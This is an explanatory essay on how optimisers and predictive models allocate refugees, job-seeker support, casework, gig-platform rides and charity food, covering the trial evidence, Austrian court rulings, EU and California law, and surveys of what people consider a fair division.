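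In 2018 Kirk Bansak, Jens Hainmueller and co-authors proposed using predictions as well. A machine-learning model trained on records of earlier arrivals estimates how likely a given refugee is to find work in each location. An optimiser then looks for the placements that maximise total predicted employment within the places available. This is the utilitarian rule, with employment as the measure of benefit.

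Refugees arrive week by week, so the optimiser has to place each family before it knows who is coming next. Suppose town A has one place left. A family arriving today has a 60% chance of finding work there and a 55% chance in town B. Next week's family will have a 60% chance in A but only 20% in B. A greedy optimiser, which picks the best available town for each family in turn, sends the first family to A, and the two chances add up to 0.8. Keeping the place for the second family raises the total to 1.15. *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method that takes uncertain future arrivals into account. It achieved over 98% of the employment possible with perfect hindsight, compared with under 90% for methods similar to the greedy one. A leading American resettlement agency uses it in a program called Annie Moore.

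For years, nobody knew how many real jobs such programs produced. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes how researchers estimated the gains by having a program reassign past arrivals, then comparing predicted employment under the new placements with actual employment under the old ones. The estimated improvement was around 20 to 40%, but part of that could be forecasting error, as with the employment agency's highest-scoring training courses. Suppose a refugee's true chance of work is 40% in every town, and each forecast is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 too low. With two towns to choose from, the higher forecast averages 45%. The program would then seem to raise employment by an eighth, even though the refugee is equally likely to find work in either town.

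*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,000 cases, each a family or a single person, that the Swiss migration authority placed between January 2020 and June 2023. For a randomly chosen half, the placement officer saw the canton that the optimiser recommended. For the rest, the officer saw a canton drawn at random from those with room, which approximates what the authority did before. Both halves had identical quotas for each canton and nationality group, so the optimiser could not succeed just by sending more people to the cantons with the most jobs. Officers did not know whether a recommendation came from the optimiser or the random draw, and they followed it about 97% of the time.

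| Outcome for each case | Gain, all years (percentage points) | Gain, 2022–2023 placements |
|---|---|---|
| Share of months employed over three years | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| An adult employed after 36 months | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| An adult kept one job for at least six months | 5.6 | 9.6 |
| An adult had an open-ended contract at three years | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| An adult worked at any time in three years | 2.3 (could be chance) | 4.8 (could be chance) |

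The top row was the trial's main measure. Without the optimiser, adults worked in 22.3% of months, so the gain is about a tenth of that. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 4.33 points, which only just excludes zero. The gain was larger for later placements, probably because the model was trained on pre-pandemic records that were a poor guide to 2020 and 2021. However, the researchers hadn't planned to compare earlier and later placements.

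Bansak and colleagues value each extra month of work at 1,950 francs to the government, through lower support payments and higher contributions, and assume a running cost of 50 francs per adult. On these figures, even the smaller gain of 0.7 months per adult is worth about 27 times the running cost, excluding the one-time expense of building the tool.

This is strong evidence that prediction can improve a public allocation without changing the quotas. It is weaker evidence about what the program would add to a careful officer's judgement, because the program was compared with nearly random assignment. The researchers expect larger gains elsewhere, since the Swiss model had no data on education, work experience or language skills.

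### What a job count leaves out

American programs have had a shorter-term target. According to *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing* (2020), the only outcome that resettlement agencies must report is whether refugees have a job 90 days after arrival, which makes it the natural one to optimise. In the Swiss trial, the two groups had similar employment rates throughout the first year and diverged only later, so anyone evaluating the program after 90 days would have concluded that it had no effect. A program aimed at 90-day employment might also send a nurse to a town with plenty of cleaning jobs rather than one with a course that would let her work as a nurse again.

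The Swiss authority chose three years of employment as its target and decided to average the predictions for the adults in each case. A month of work for someone in a couple therefore counts half as much as a month for a single person. An authority that cared about the number of people in work would have added the predictions instead. The target doesn't include wages or the quality of housing.

The assignment does not take the refugees' own wishes into account, apart from a few legal exceptions such as close family ties and health needs. Only about 5% of cases in the comparison group left their canton within three years, but the law restricts such moves, so the figure is weak evidence of how many were happy there. *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching* proposes a compromise in which the planner sets a minimum for average predicted employment, and the program then follows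 families' preferences as far as that minimum allows. The planner still has to decide how much predicted employment to give up to satisfy more preferences.

Switzerland's nationality quotas also limit how far a program can raise employment by placing refugees where their language is spoken, because each canton must take its share of each large group. Bansak and colleagues cite research showing that placement on the matching side of the French–German language border more than doubles a refugee's employment over the first five years. If refugees' employment were all that mattered, the authority would relax the quotas, but cantons that agreed to share responsibility for asylum may have other reasons to keep them.

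The average can also rise while some groups gain little. In *Group Fairness in Dynamic Refugee Assignment* (2023), Freund, Lykouris and co-authors tested placement programs on American and Dutch data and found that the benefits varied widely by country of origin, age and education. They then added fairness requirements, including a version of maximin for groups, which reduced total employment by roughly 1 to 5% in simulations. That loss is small compared with the one in the job-coach example, perhaps because a place that suits one refugee often doesn't suit another.

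The Swiss trial compared the whole range of outcomes in the two groups and found no sign that the program made the worst outcomes worse, though some individuals may have done worse than if they had been assigned at random. The gains were clearest for steady jobs, and the trial couldn't establish that more families had any work. In the comparison group, 43% of adults had no job in three years. The results support the program less strongly if the priority is helping these adults than if it is increasing months of employment.

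### Three groups of job seekers in Austria

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, built a system that predicted employment for a different purpose. It had been developing the system since 2016 and planned to make its advisers use it from January 2021, according to a judgment of the country's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, *Ro 2021/04/0010-11*, 2023). The system estimated each job seeker's chance of finding work and suggested one of three groups. The high group was for people with at least a 66% chance of three months' work within the next seven months, and the low group was for people with less than a 25% chance of six months' work within two years. Everyone else was in the middle group.

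As PPC Land explains, the group determined which support measures and funds a person could get. The AMS wanted to concentrate its expensive courses on the middle group. It reasoned that people in the high group would find work anyway and that courses did little for people in the low group. The low group would get a separate, cheaper counselling service instead. Internal training slides published by epicenter.works (2020) show that the agency's management target for the effectiveness of training covered only the middle group. According to the slides, advisers were to refer all clients to jobs, whatever their chances.

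An agency that wants the most jobs per euro could defend this choice, while one that gives priority to the worst-off would do nearly the opposite. But the system didn't quite fit even the utilitarian aim, because it predicted people's chances of finding work, not how much a course would improve those chances. Suppose a course raises one person's chance from 20% to 35% and another's from 50% to 55%. The first person gains three times as much, but the second is more likely to get the course. The plan therefore relied on the assumption that courses generally help people with middling chances most, which a forecast of employment can't confirm.

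The public argument was mostly about something else. Kontrast.at, a left-leaning outlet, reported that mothers and people over 50 would lose points. A version of the model that became public in 2018 gave each person a score s and turned it into a probability:

chance of work = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Being a woman reduced the score s by 0.14, and having care duties reduced it by another 0.15, but only for women. A man with a score of 0 has a 50% chance. An otherwise identical woman has a 46.5% chance, or 42.8% if she also looks after children or a relative.

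The agency's head, Johannes Kopf, replied that the deductions described disadvantages that women already faced in the labour market. That is a fair defence of the forecast, because if employers do discriminate, a model that ignored sex would overestimate women's chances. Whether the forecast should determine who gets help is a separate question. A woman whom the deductions moved from the high group to the middle would have got more help, while one moved from the middle to the low group would have lost access to courses.

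The agency also defended the system's accuracy, telling Jungle World that it was right 85% of the time, the best rate of any such system in the EU. At that rate, 15% of people are put in the wrong group. *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019), a leaflet from the social affairs ministry (BMASGK), stressed that an adviser always made the final decision on a client's group. An adviser who knew that a client had just recovered from an illness could correct the forecast, but couldn't change what the agency offered to people in the low group.

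*Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit?* (Allhutter and Mager, 2021) reports that civil-rights organisations protested. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned the system for lack of a legal basis. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December, and the authority appealed, according to the Austrian Parliament. In 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the system didn't breach European data protection law (Eurofound, 2025). The court was persuaded because advisers interviewed every client and had the training and authority to correct the computer's results.

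The AMS won its court case, but by then it had already had to delete the data, and the project is dead, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The case was about whether the agency could process people's data in this way and who really made the decisions. A judge could answer both questions without considering whether the middle group should get the money.

### Taking turns

An employer assigning work has to consider what each worker ends up doing as well as what gets done. Many American foster-care agencies use rotation, which gives each new child's case to the caseworker who has waited longest for one. Rotation is easy to check and gives everyone the same number of cases, but it ignores everything else about the cases. *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (Highsmith, 2026) quotes a caseworker who once had a baby on her caseload die, and whose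 manager has since asked her before assigning her another baby.

Highsmith's alternative keeps caseloads equal but uses workers' preferences to decide who gets which cases. Each worker states how much she values each kind of case. A computer then gives everyone imaginary money and sets prices for chances of receiving future cases. If a worker would buy more than her share, the computer cuts her budget, and if she would buy less, it raises it. It keeps adjusting until everyone can expect the same number of cases and every case will be taken. When a case arrives, the computer picks a caseworker at random, weighted by the chances each worker bought.

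Suppose Ana and Ben share ten teenagers' cases and ten babies' cases. Ana values a teenager's case at 3 and a baby's at 1, and Ben has the opposite preferences. Under rotation, each gets about five of each kind, for a total value of about 20 each. Under Highsmith's mechanism, Ana takes the teenagers' cases and Ben takes the babies'. Each still has ten cases, but the total value to each rises to 30, entirely because they swapped cases.

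One worker can lose if both prefer the same cases. Suppose Ben values a teenager's case at 2 and a baby's at 1. Ana's preference for teenagers is stronger, so she still gets all ten. Her total rises from 20 to 30, and Ben's falls from 15 to 10. The new allocation is efficient, because no further exchange would benefit both of them, but it isn't a Pareto improvement on rotation. Highsmith acknowledges that the mechanism doesn't make every worker better off than rotation does. Ben could also lie that he values teenagers' cases at 4 and get all of them himself. Highsmith proves that no mechanism can be efficient, balanced in the long run and immune to such lies. In large workplaces with many kinds of case, the chance of gaining much from a lie becomes very small, provided the agency balances the number of cases and not their difficulty.

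Caseloads are also less evenly balanced than under rotation. With N cases per worker, the average deviation from an equal share is at most √N. The median American caseworker handles 55 cases a year, or about 14 a quarter, so the average deviation could be almost four cases a quarter. No mechanism can guarantee both efficiency and exact balance.

Agencies don't agree on what to equalise when they assign cases. In a survey that Highsmith cites, caseworkers and supervisors mentioned equalising turns, current caseloads, the number of children and the difficulty of cases. Equalising current caseloads gives more work to anyone who closes cases quickly. Some supervisors instead match cases to workers' skills, and experienced workers described being overwhelmed by difficult cases.

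Foster children's welfare also matters, and they have no say in the market. The new mechanism should benefit them if caseworkers prefer the cases they handle well, but it could harm them if caseworkers prefer easy cases that they neglect. Highsmith shows how an agency could predict which will happen. Because rotation assigns cases more or less at random, the agency can use past records to estimate how well each worker does with each kind of case, then use a short survey to learn what workers prefer. In simulations with about 20 workers, this check predicted the direction of the effect correctly about 90% of the time. No agency has tried the mechanism yet, so the evidence for it comes from proofs and simulations.

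### Interesting errors and dull ones

Duckworth, Zlatev and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being*, put workers' satisfaction into the objective function. Their analysts check trading data for errors before an investment fund publishes its daily price. Many of the alerts are false alarms. The program estimates how long analyst a would need for task t:

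expected time = average time for that type of task × complexity / the analyst's efficiency

If such a task takes 20 minutes on average, has a complexity of 1.5, and goes to an analyst who works twice as fast as usual, the program estimates that it will take 15 minutes. It uses these times to calculate the probability that each analyst will finish the day's tasks, giving priority to the urgent ones. It measures well-being by the probability that an alert is a real error (which analysts find more rewarding) and by the analyst's stated preference for that kind of task.

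These aims can conflict. If only speed counted, an analyst who is very quick at dismissing false alarms would get nothing else all day. Duckworth and colleagues search for good compromises with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters promising allocations and keeps the best. They report that it did better than both simple rules and current practice, and that it could improve well-being while still being more efficient than current practice. They checked the model on two years of data from a large asset manager, but the published tests use simulated data for privacy reasons.

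If current practice is wasteful, both sides can gain, and the employer has to decide how much an analyst's boredom is worth only once the waste is gone. Duckworth and colleagues offer a commercial argument for well-being, which is that replacing an analyst costs 50 to 125% of a year's salary. That argument supports improving well-being only as far as doing so prevents resignations. An analyst with a mortgage and no other offers could be miserable at no cost to the firm. The measure of well-being also leaves out a good deal. The paper reports that junior analysts at Goldman Sachs worked 95 hours a week on average, and giving them more interesting errors would do little to help them.

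### Shifts, rides and pay

Shop and restaurant staff often care most about when they work. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026) describes how linked programs record hours, apply an employer's rules and calculate pay. For instance, a rule that automatically deducts breaks can reduce someone's pay without anyone deciding to that week.

The best-known experiment on work schedules took place at the clothing chain Gap. Joan Williams, Susan Lambert, Saravanan Kesavan and co-authors randomly selected some of 28 stores in San Francisco and Chicago to give staff more regular shifts and let them swap shifts through an app, among other changes. Sales rose, the stores used slightly less labour, and staff reported sleeping better. The researchers also found that much of the instability in schedules came from head office changing promotions and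 deliveries at short notice, not from unpredictable customers. Many managers had wrongly believed that schedules that were better for staff would be worse for the firm.

Ride-hailing companies allocate work minute by minute. In *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, Lyft's researchers describe a new dispatch method that considers both the current ride and how much each driver could earn afterwards from wherever it ends. Lyft tested the method by switching it on and off in whole cities, because two dispatch systems running side by side would have competed for the same drivers. Drivers served more passengers with the new method, so drivers, riders and Lyft could all gain, though the evidence comes from the company itself.

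Changes to prices and pay have produced clearer losers. The economist Juan Camilo Castillo used Uber data from Houston to compare surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high, with uniform fares. He estimated that riders gained and that drivers and the company lost a little. Surge pricing passes the utilitarian test if everyone's dollars count equally, but drivers needn't accept that test. Reuben Binns and co-authors studied 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025). After Uber introduced a pricing system that varied pay from trip to trip, drivers earned less per hour and waited longer between jobs, and Uber kept more of the fare. The drivers had volunteered their data, so they may not be typical, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

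| Change | Firm | Customers | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier shifts at Gap | Sales up about 3%, labour down about 2% | No direct measure | Better sleep |
| New dispatch method at Lyft | Over $30 million more revenue a year | Millions more rides a year | More passengers |
| Surge pricing in Houston | Loss of about 0.5% of gross revenue | Gain of about 3.6% | Loss of about 1% |
| New pricing system at Uber in Britain | Median share of fares up from 25% to 29% | No direct measure | Lower hourly pay, longer waits |

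Drivers' and customers' interests conflict most directly over waiting time. Suppose a platform pays €30 for each hour with a passenger and nothing for waiting. A driver who has a passenger 60% of the time earns €18 an hour. If the platform signs up more drivers and that share falls to 40%, she earns €12. Customers get rides sooner, and the platform pays nothing for the extra waiting. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) cites workers from the United States and a dozen other countries who described waiting without pay for 30 to 50% of their working hours. Human Rights Watch campaigns for stronger protection, and much of its evidence comes from food delivery. In one French survey it cites, couriers in Paris and Bordeaux worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses.

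### What the law requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had fully done so, according to an EUobserver count cited by the Hungarian news site 444 in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Several others had adopted parts of it.

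The directive presumes that people are employees if a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. It also bars platforms from dismissing anyone by algorithm, tracking people who are off duty or predicting who will join a union. According to Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025), platforms also may not process data on workers' emotional state, and must assess the risks to workers' data. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* adds that workers can get information about automated systems, ask a human to review significant decisions and contest decisions that affect their working conditions.

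The EU's AI Act, which also applies to other employers, classes an AI system as high-risk if it allocates tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, evaluates their performance, or helps decide on promotion or dismissal. From December 2027, employers who use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it and tell workers about it before putting it into use. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

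California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a narrower law on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a human must corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the worker afterwards. The law doesn't define "primarily", so the courts will probably have to. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $500 per violation. An earlier draft would have let workers sue for damages, but the final law leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

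A broader bill would also have covered job assignments and independent contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Newsom vetoed it in 2025. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that he complained it would have forced businesses to send out notices about "even the most innocuous tools". He also feared that its limits on customer ratings could stop firms rewarding their best workers. The new law therefore doesn't regulate how software assigns shifts, although 90% of American managers in an OECD survey said they had at least one tool for algorithmic management, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026).

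These laws mostly forbid certain uses of data, require employers to explain their systems, and give people a way to challenge the result. None of them specifies what an employer should maximise. A platform could comply with every rule above whether it sends each ride to the nearest driver, to keep customers' waits short, or to the driver who has earned least that day. A driver who asks why she got so few rides might learn that she was usually the second nearest, and a human reviewer could confirm it. If she thinks rides should go to whoever has waited longest, she can't show that the system made an error. In Europe, her representatives can argue for that rule, because platforms must consult them before changing the system substantially.

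This restraint is defensible because a legislature could hardly choose the right objective for every warehouse, hospital and taxi firm. Limits also protect people from some of the worst results, whatever the employer's objective. They can also change which plan is best. If a country treats drivers as employees and counts waiting as working time, the platform has to pay at least the minimum wage for it. Keeping spare drivers on the road then costs money, so a program that minimises costs will keep fewer of them. Those who remain earn more per hour, some of the others lose their work, and customers wait longer.

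## What people say when asked how to allocate

The laws on algorithmic management leave the choice of objective to employers. One alternative is to ask the people affected what they think is fair and build their answers into the system. Researchers have tried this for allocating food donations and, in simulations, kidneys. Others had long been asking people about fair division, and found that the answers depend on more than any simple rule takes into account.

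### Twelve grapefruit and twelve avocados

In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked people to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between two men, Jones and Smith, who can't trade afterwards. In one version, the men want the fruit only for its vitamin F. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and none from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either.

A second version is about taste. Jones will pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and hates avocados, while Smith likes both equally and will pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. In a third version, nobody knows how much vitamin the fruit contains, and the figures of 100 and 50 are only what Jones and Smith believe. Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. Each found one version at the end of the entrance examination and had five minutes to choose a division.

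| Jones gets | Smith gets | Needs | Tastes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 2% | 35% | 7% |

When the men differed in their needs, 82% of respondents chose the third row, the maximin answer, which gives each man 800 milligrams. Only 2% chose the last row, which gives Jones 1,200 milligrams and Smith 600, although both the utilitarian rule and Nash welfare select it. When the men differed in their tastes, the last row was the most popular. When they differed in their beliefs, a third of respondents ignored the beliefs and split everything equally, although both men would have preferred the fourth row.

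The numbers describing Jones and Smith are the same in all three versions, so a rule that uses only those numbers must give the same allocation each time. A welfare economist could reply that a milligram of a vitamin and a cent of willingness to pay are different kinds of benefit, and that a good rule would start by measuring the right one. That's fair, but somebody then has to sort claims into needs and tastes before applying the formula. Yaari and Bar-Hillel mention a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials, and it isn't obvious whether that claim is a need or a taste.

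Another version was about needs only. Smith needs vitamin G, which is found in avocados, and Jones needs vitamin F from grapefruit but can use it only if he also gets half as much vitamin G. In both this version and the first, if Jones gets v milligrams, the most Smith can get is 1,200 − v/2. Under the welfarism theorem, a ranking should depend only on such benefits, but just 37% now chose 800 milligrams each, and 38% chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith. Two differences between the versions weaken this evidence against the theorem. The men now need different vitamins, so respondents had some reason to doubt that 800 milligrams of one was worth as much as 800 of the other. The researchers also left out one of the original options by mistake.

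Yaari and Bar-Hillel then made Smith's body worse at extracting vitamin F. Equalising the two men's vitamins now costs much more of the total.

| Smith's vitamin F per fruit | Price of fairness under maximin | Chose maximin | Chose the largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg | 11% | 82% | 2% |
| 20 mg | 44% | 82% | 3% |
| 9.1 mg | 69% | 38% | 12% |

Support for maximin held up when choosing it meant giving up 44% of the possible total, but collapsed somewhere between 44% and 69%. Most of those who abandoned it did not switch to the utilitarian answer. In the version about tastes, support for maximin fell from 28% to 6% when Smith's willingness to pay was reduced from 50 cents to 20 cents. Respondents apparently wanted to compensate someone for a poor metabolism but not for a weaker liking for fruit.

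Schokkaert and Overlaet (1989), in *Moral Intuitions and Economic Models of Distributive Justice*, asked similar questions about income from production. Their respondents saw effort as the main justification for unequal incomes but disagreed strongly about whether to reward innate ability.

Critics say that respondents to such questionnaires have too little incentive to answer carefully, a weakness that Herreiner and Puppe (2007) acknowledge in their own study of fairness criteria. Yaari and Bar-Hillel admit that they can't tell whether people would divide real fruit in the same way. But they found that economists gave much the same answers as the applicants, even when the economists had several weeks to think about the version on beliefs.

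How the question is asked matters too. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses a recent dataset in which 150 people imagined themselves as one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure. Some said whether their share was acceptable, and others chose whether to keep it or swap with another pirate. Their judgements of fairness depended on which question they got and on whether they could see the other pirates' shares.

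### A food charity puts its deliveries to a vote

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and canteens, and volunteers drive it to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Dispatchers decide where each donation goes, and each may handle more than 100 on a busy day. They often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software to spread the food more fairly without sending volunteers on long drives. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year spent designing that software with the people involved.

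The study had 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one. Three were the charity's staff, eight came from recipient organisations, six were volunteers and six were donors. All but one person were white. The people who eat the food did not take part. Employees of the recipient organisations represented their interests because, according to the researchers, these clients had little experience of how deliveries work and the charity had no contact details for them.

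Earlier interviews supplied eight factors to consider, including travel time, local poverty and the time since an organisation's last donation. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two made-up organisations should get a donation. From the answers, a program estimated that person's weights β in a formula of this kind:

score = β₁ × travel time + β₂ × poverty rate + β₃ × weeks since last donation + …

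Participants who continued also wrote their own rule by assigning points to each factor. They then compared it with the model learned from their answers, looked at cases where the two disagreed, and picked the one that represented them better. Ten of the fifteen who got this far picked the learned model. One man picked his own rule, although it predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought that a policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

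A staff member found that her two models reflected different priorities. Comparing pairs of organisations for the first model made her think about driving times, while writing a rule for the second made her think about income and poverty. She chose the first because she found it more practical. An agency could therefore get different criteria from the same person depending on how it asks.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the available organisations, and the program combines the rankings by the Borda count. With m organisations, a model gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second and none to its last. Votes are weighted by the participant's role, because all but one of the participants who discussed it wanted this. The average of their suggestions gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Each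 group's share is divided among its members, so one staff member has about as much influence as five people from recipient organisations.

The Borda count violates independence, which could affect who gets the food. Suppose the staff, with 46 votes, prefer pantry A to pantry B, and everyone else, with 54 votes, prefers B to A. B wins. Then a third pantry, C, opens. The staff rank it between A and B, and everyone else ranks it last. Each first place earns two points and each second place earns one, so A gets 146 points, B gets 108 and C gets 46. The food now goes to A, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. By Arrow's theorem, other ways of combining rankings have comparable defects.

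The program shows a dispatcher the 12 highest-scoring organisations, with each group's average ranking of them, and the dispatcher makes the decision.

Every participant's model gave some weight to both distance and need, but staff gave much more weight to travel time and the time since the last donation than to anything else. The other groups weighted everything except the organisation's size fairly evenly. People disagreed about whether large or small organisations should come first, and even the three staff members had different views on size. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. Some did, but others gave equal weight to the recipients' needs.

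Lee and colleagues tested the program on 1,760 donations from 2018.

| Five months of donations | Dispatchers | Combined votes |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of donations per organisation | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
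| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The program sent food to poorer areas and also cut the typical distance, so there was little of the feared conflict between equity and efficiency. The organisation with 59 donations might disagree. Choosing at random among organisations that could take the food gave an even lower Gini coefficient of 0.32, so votes aren't needed to share donations more equally than the dispatchers did. The participants' views had more effect on the poverty rates of the areas that received food, which a random choice would have left about the same. A test on old records can't show whether a pantry would have accepted the food or a volunteer would have driven it.

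### Which patient gets the kidney

Some patients who need a kidney have a willing but incompatible donor. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors, and an optimiser looks for the swaps that produce the most transplants. Several plans may tie, as when one pair could swap with either of two others and one patient goes without a kidney either way. The standard software's choice then depends on technical details of its search.

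Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public opinion to break the ties. They asked 100 paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk which characteristics of patients a kidney policy should consider. Age came up 80 times (the question had mentioned it as an example), followed by health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then chose between made-up patients who were 30 or 70, had drunk once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and either had no other major health problems or had skin cancer in remission. The young, healthy, light drinker won 94% of the comparisons, and the old, heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission won 6%.

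To turn these choices into priorities, Freedman and colleagues gave each type of patient a score p, chosen to fit the formula

chance that people choose i over j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The favourite scores 1, and an otherwise identical patient with a history of skin cancer scores 0.236, so the formula predicts that a random respondent would choose the favourite 1/1.236, or about 81%, of the time. Nearly everyone might prefer the favourite only very slightly, so the scores don't show that saving the favourite is four times as important. Freedman and colleagues point this out, and they use the scores only to choose between plans with the largest possible number of transplants. Nobody had asked the respondents whether to save two favoured patients before three others.

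In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the priorities. With the priorities, the most favoured patients found a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of this difference was among pairs whose blood types are hard to match. When the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, the results hardly changed. So if people agree on the order of patients, disagreements about how much more one matters than another have little effect on who gets a kidney, at least while the scores only break ties.

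Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange. They write that patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff would need a say, and that the people making the judgments should be able to consult experts, for example about the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission.

### Different answers on different days

Most projects of this kind ask each person once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 112 people about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six questions, changing only the order in which the details appeared. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, people almost always repeated their earlier answer. On controversial questions, about 10 to 18% of a person's answers differed from that person's usual choice. Accidental choices explain little of this, because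 participants in the larger of the paper's two studies had to confirm each choice and could go back, and they went back less than 2% of the time.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions. They changed their answers about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when a choice involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models matched.

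If the changes are random, a large survey can still identify the option most people prefer. Suppose 60% of people favour patient A, and everyone gives the wrong answer 15% of the time. A then gets 57% of the votes (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15) and still wins. One person's random errors matter much more when only three people control 46% of the votes, as at 412 Food Rescue.

Some changes in people's answers are considered revisions rather than errors. One volunteer in Pittsburgh had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, then decided while writing a rule that size shouldn't matter. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer factors over time, while others seemed to vary at random. They argue that a system should follow a considered change of mind and ignore the effects of tiredness, but choices between pairs of patients don't show which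 of the two caused a change. Asking people for their reasons would help, though it would take longer.

### What a majority can't settle

People who build a system from survey answers first decide whom to ask and what to ask them. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a review of 80 papers on participatory AI, finds that most projects consult people about particular settings but don't let them make the main design decisions. 412 Food Rescue's participants had more control, since they shaped the factors, the weights and each group's share of the vote. But the researchers picked the Borda count, and one participant said he was okay with it because he didn't know what the alternative would be.

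*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) uses the preferences of 18 of the food charity's stakeholders to simulate how a program could learn the combining rule. People would still have to supply the judgements it learns from. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes AI systems made of components from many contributors, who could then claim a say in the system's use. It mentions both the Borda count and weighting decisions by contribution, and states that its own test systems had no collective governance. Weighting by contribution would suit a club better than a public service, because the people who depend most on an allocation may have contributed nothing.

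A list of options can also leave out what people want most. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* discusses software that assigns students to schools and argues that relying on individual preferences may hinder distributive justice. A parent who is asked to rank five bad schools can't use the ranking to say that the district should fix them.

People may also change their views once they experience the result. Boston dropped its school timetable after families saw their children's hours, and the ramp-meter shutdown changed some drivers' minds. Lee and colleagues interviewed their participants before the charity had spent months using the program for real deliveries, so pantries that lost donations could not yet object.

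Even a large, stable and well-informed majority may be wrong. Most people in the kidney study rejected race as a ground for priority. If most had accepted it, few readers would conclude that a hospital should use race, so those readers already hold a principle that overrides the survey. Yaari and Bar-Hillel similarly say of their own results that a theory of justice has to be tested against people's moral intuitions, but that at some point one must be ready to keep the theory and reject the intuition.

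So survey answers are evidence about fairness, and sometimes good evidence. If 98% of people reject the utilitarian division of some grapefruit, a utilitarian should at least explain why they are mistaken. Anyone who favours maximin should likewise explain why the 47% who chose the utilitarian division in one of the taste problems are mistaken.

### Accepting a decision one disagrees with

Another reason to involve people applies even if they don't know the right answer. If everyone affected has a fair say, the result may be legitimate even for those who would have chosen differently. Voters routinely accept governments they voted against. Lee and colleagues call a policy legitimate when the people under it have good reason to support it, and having had a fair part in making it could be one.

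Their interviews give this view some support. All the participants said including several groups made the program and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy. Eight came to see the charity more favourably, and some of them said making the decisions themselves had shown them how hard it was. Most didn't mind that other people's models differed from theirs, and the couple who volunteered together called the differences "the point of democracy".

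People also agreed more readily about the procedure than about the deliveries. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave the staff the largest share of the vote and donors the smallest or joint smallest. This helps answer the objection that a procedure only replaces one dispute with another, because people who disagree about poverty and driving times may still agree on who should decide.

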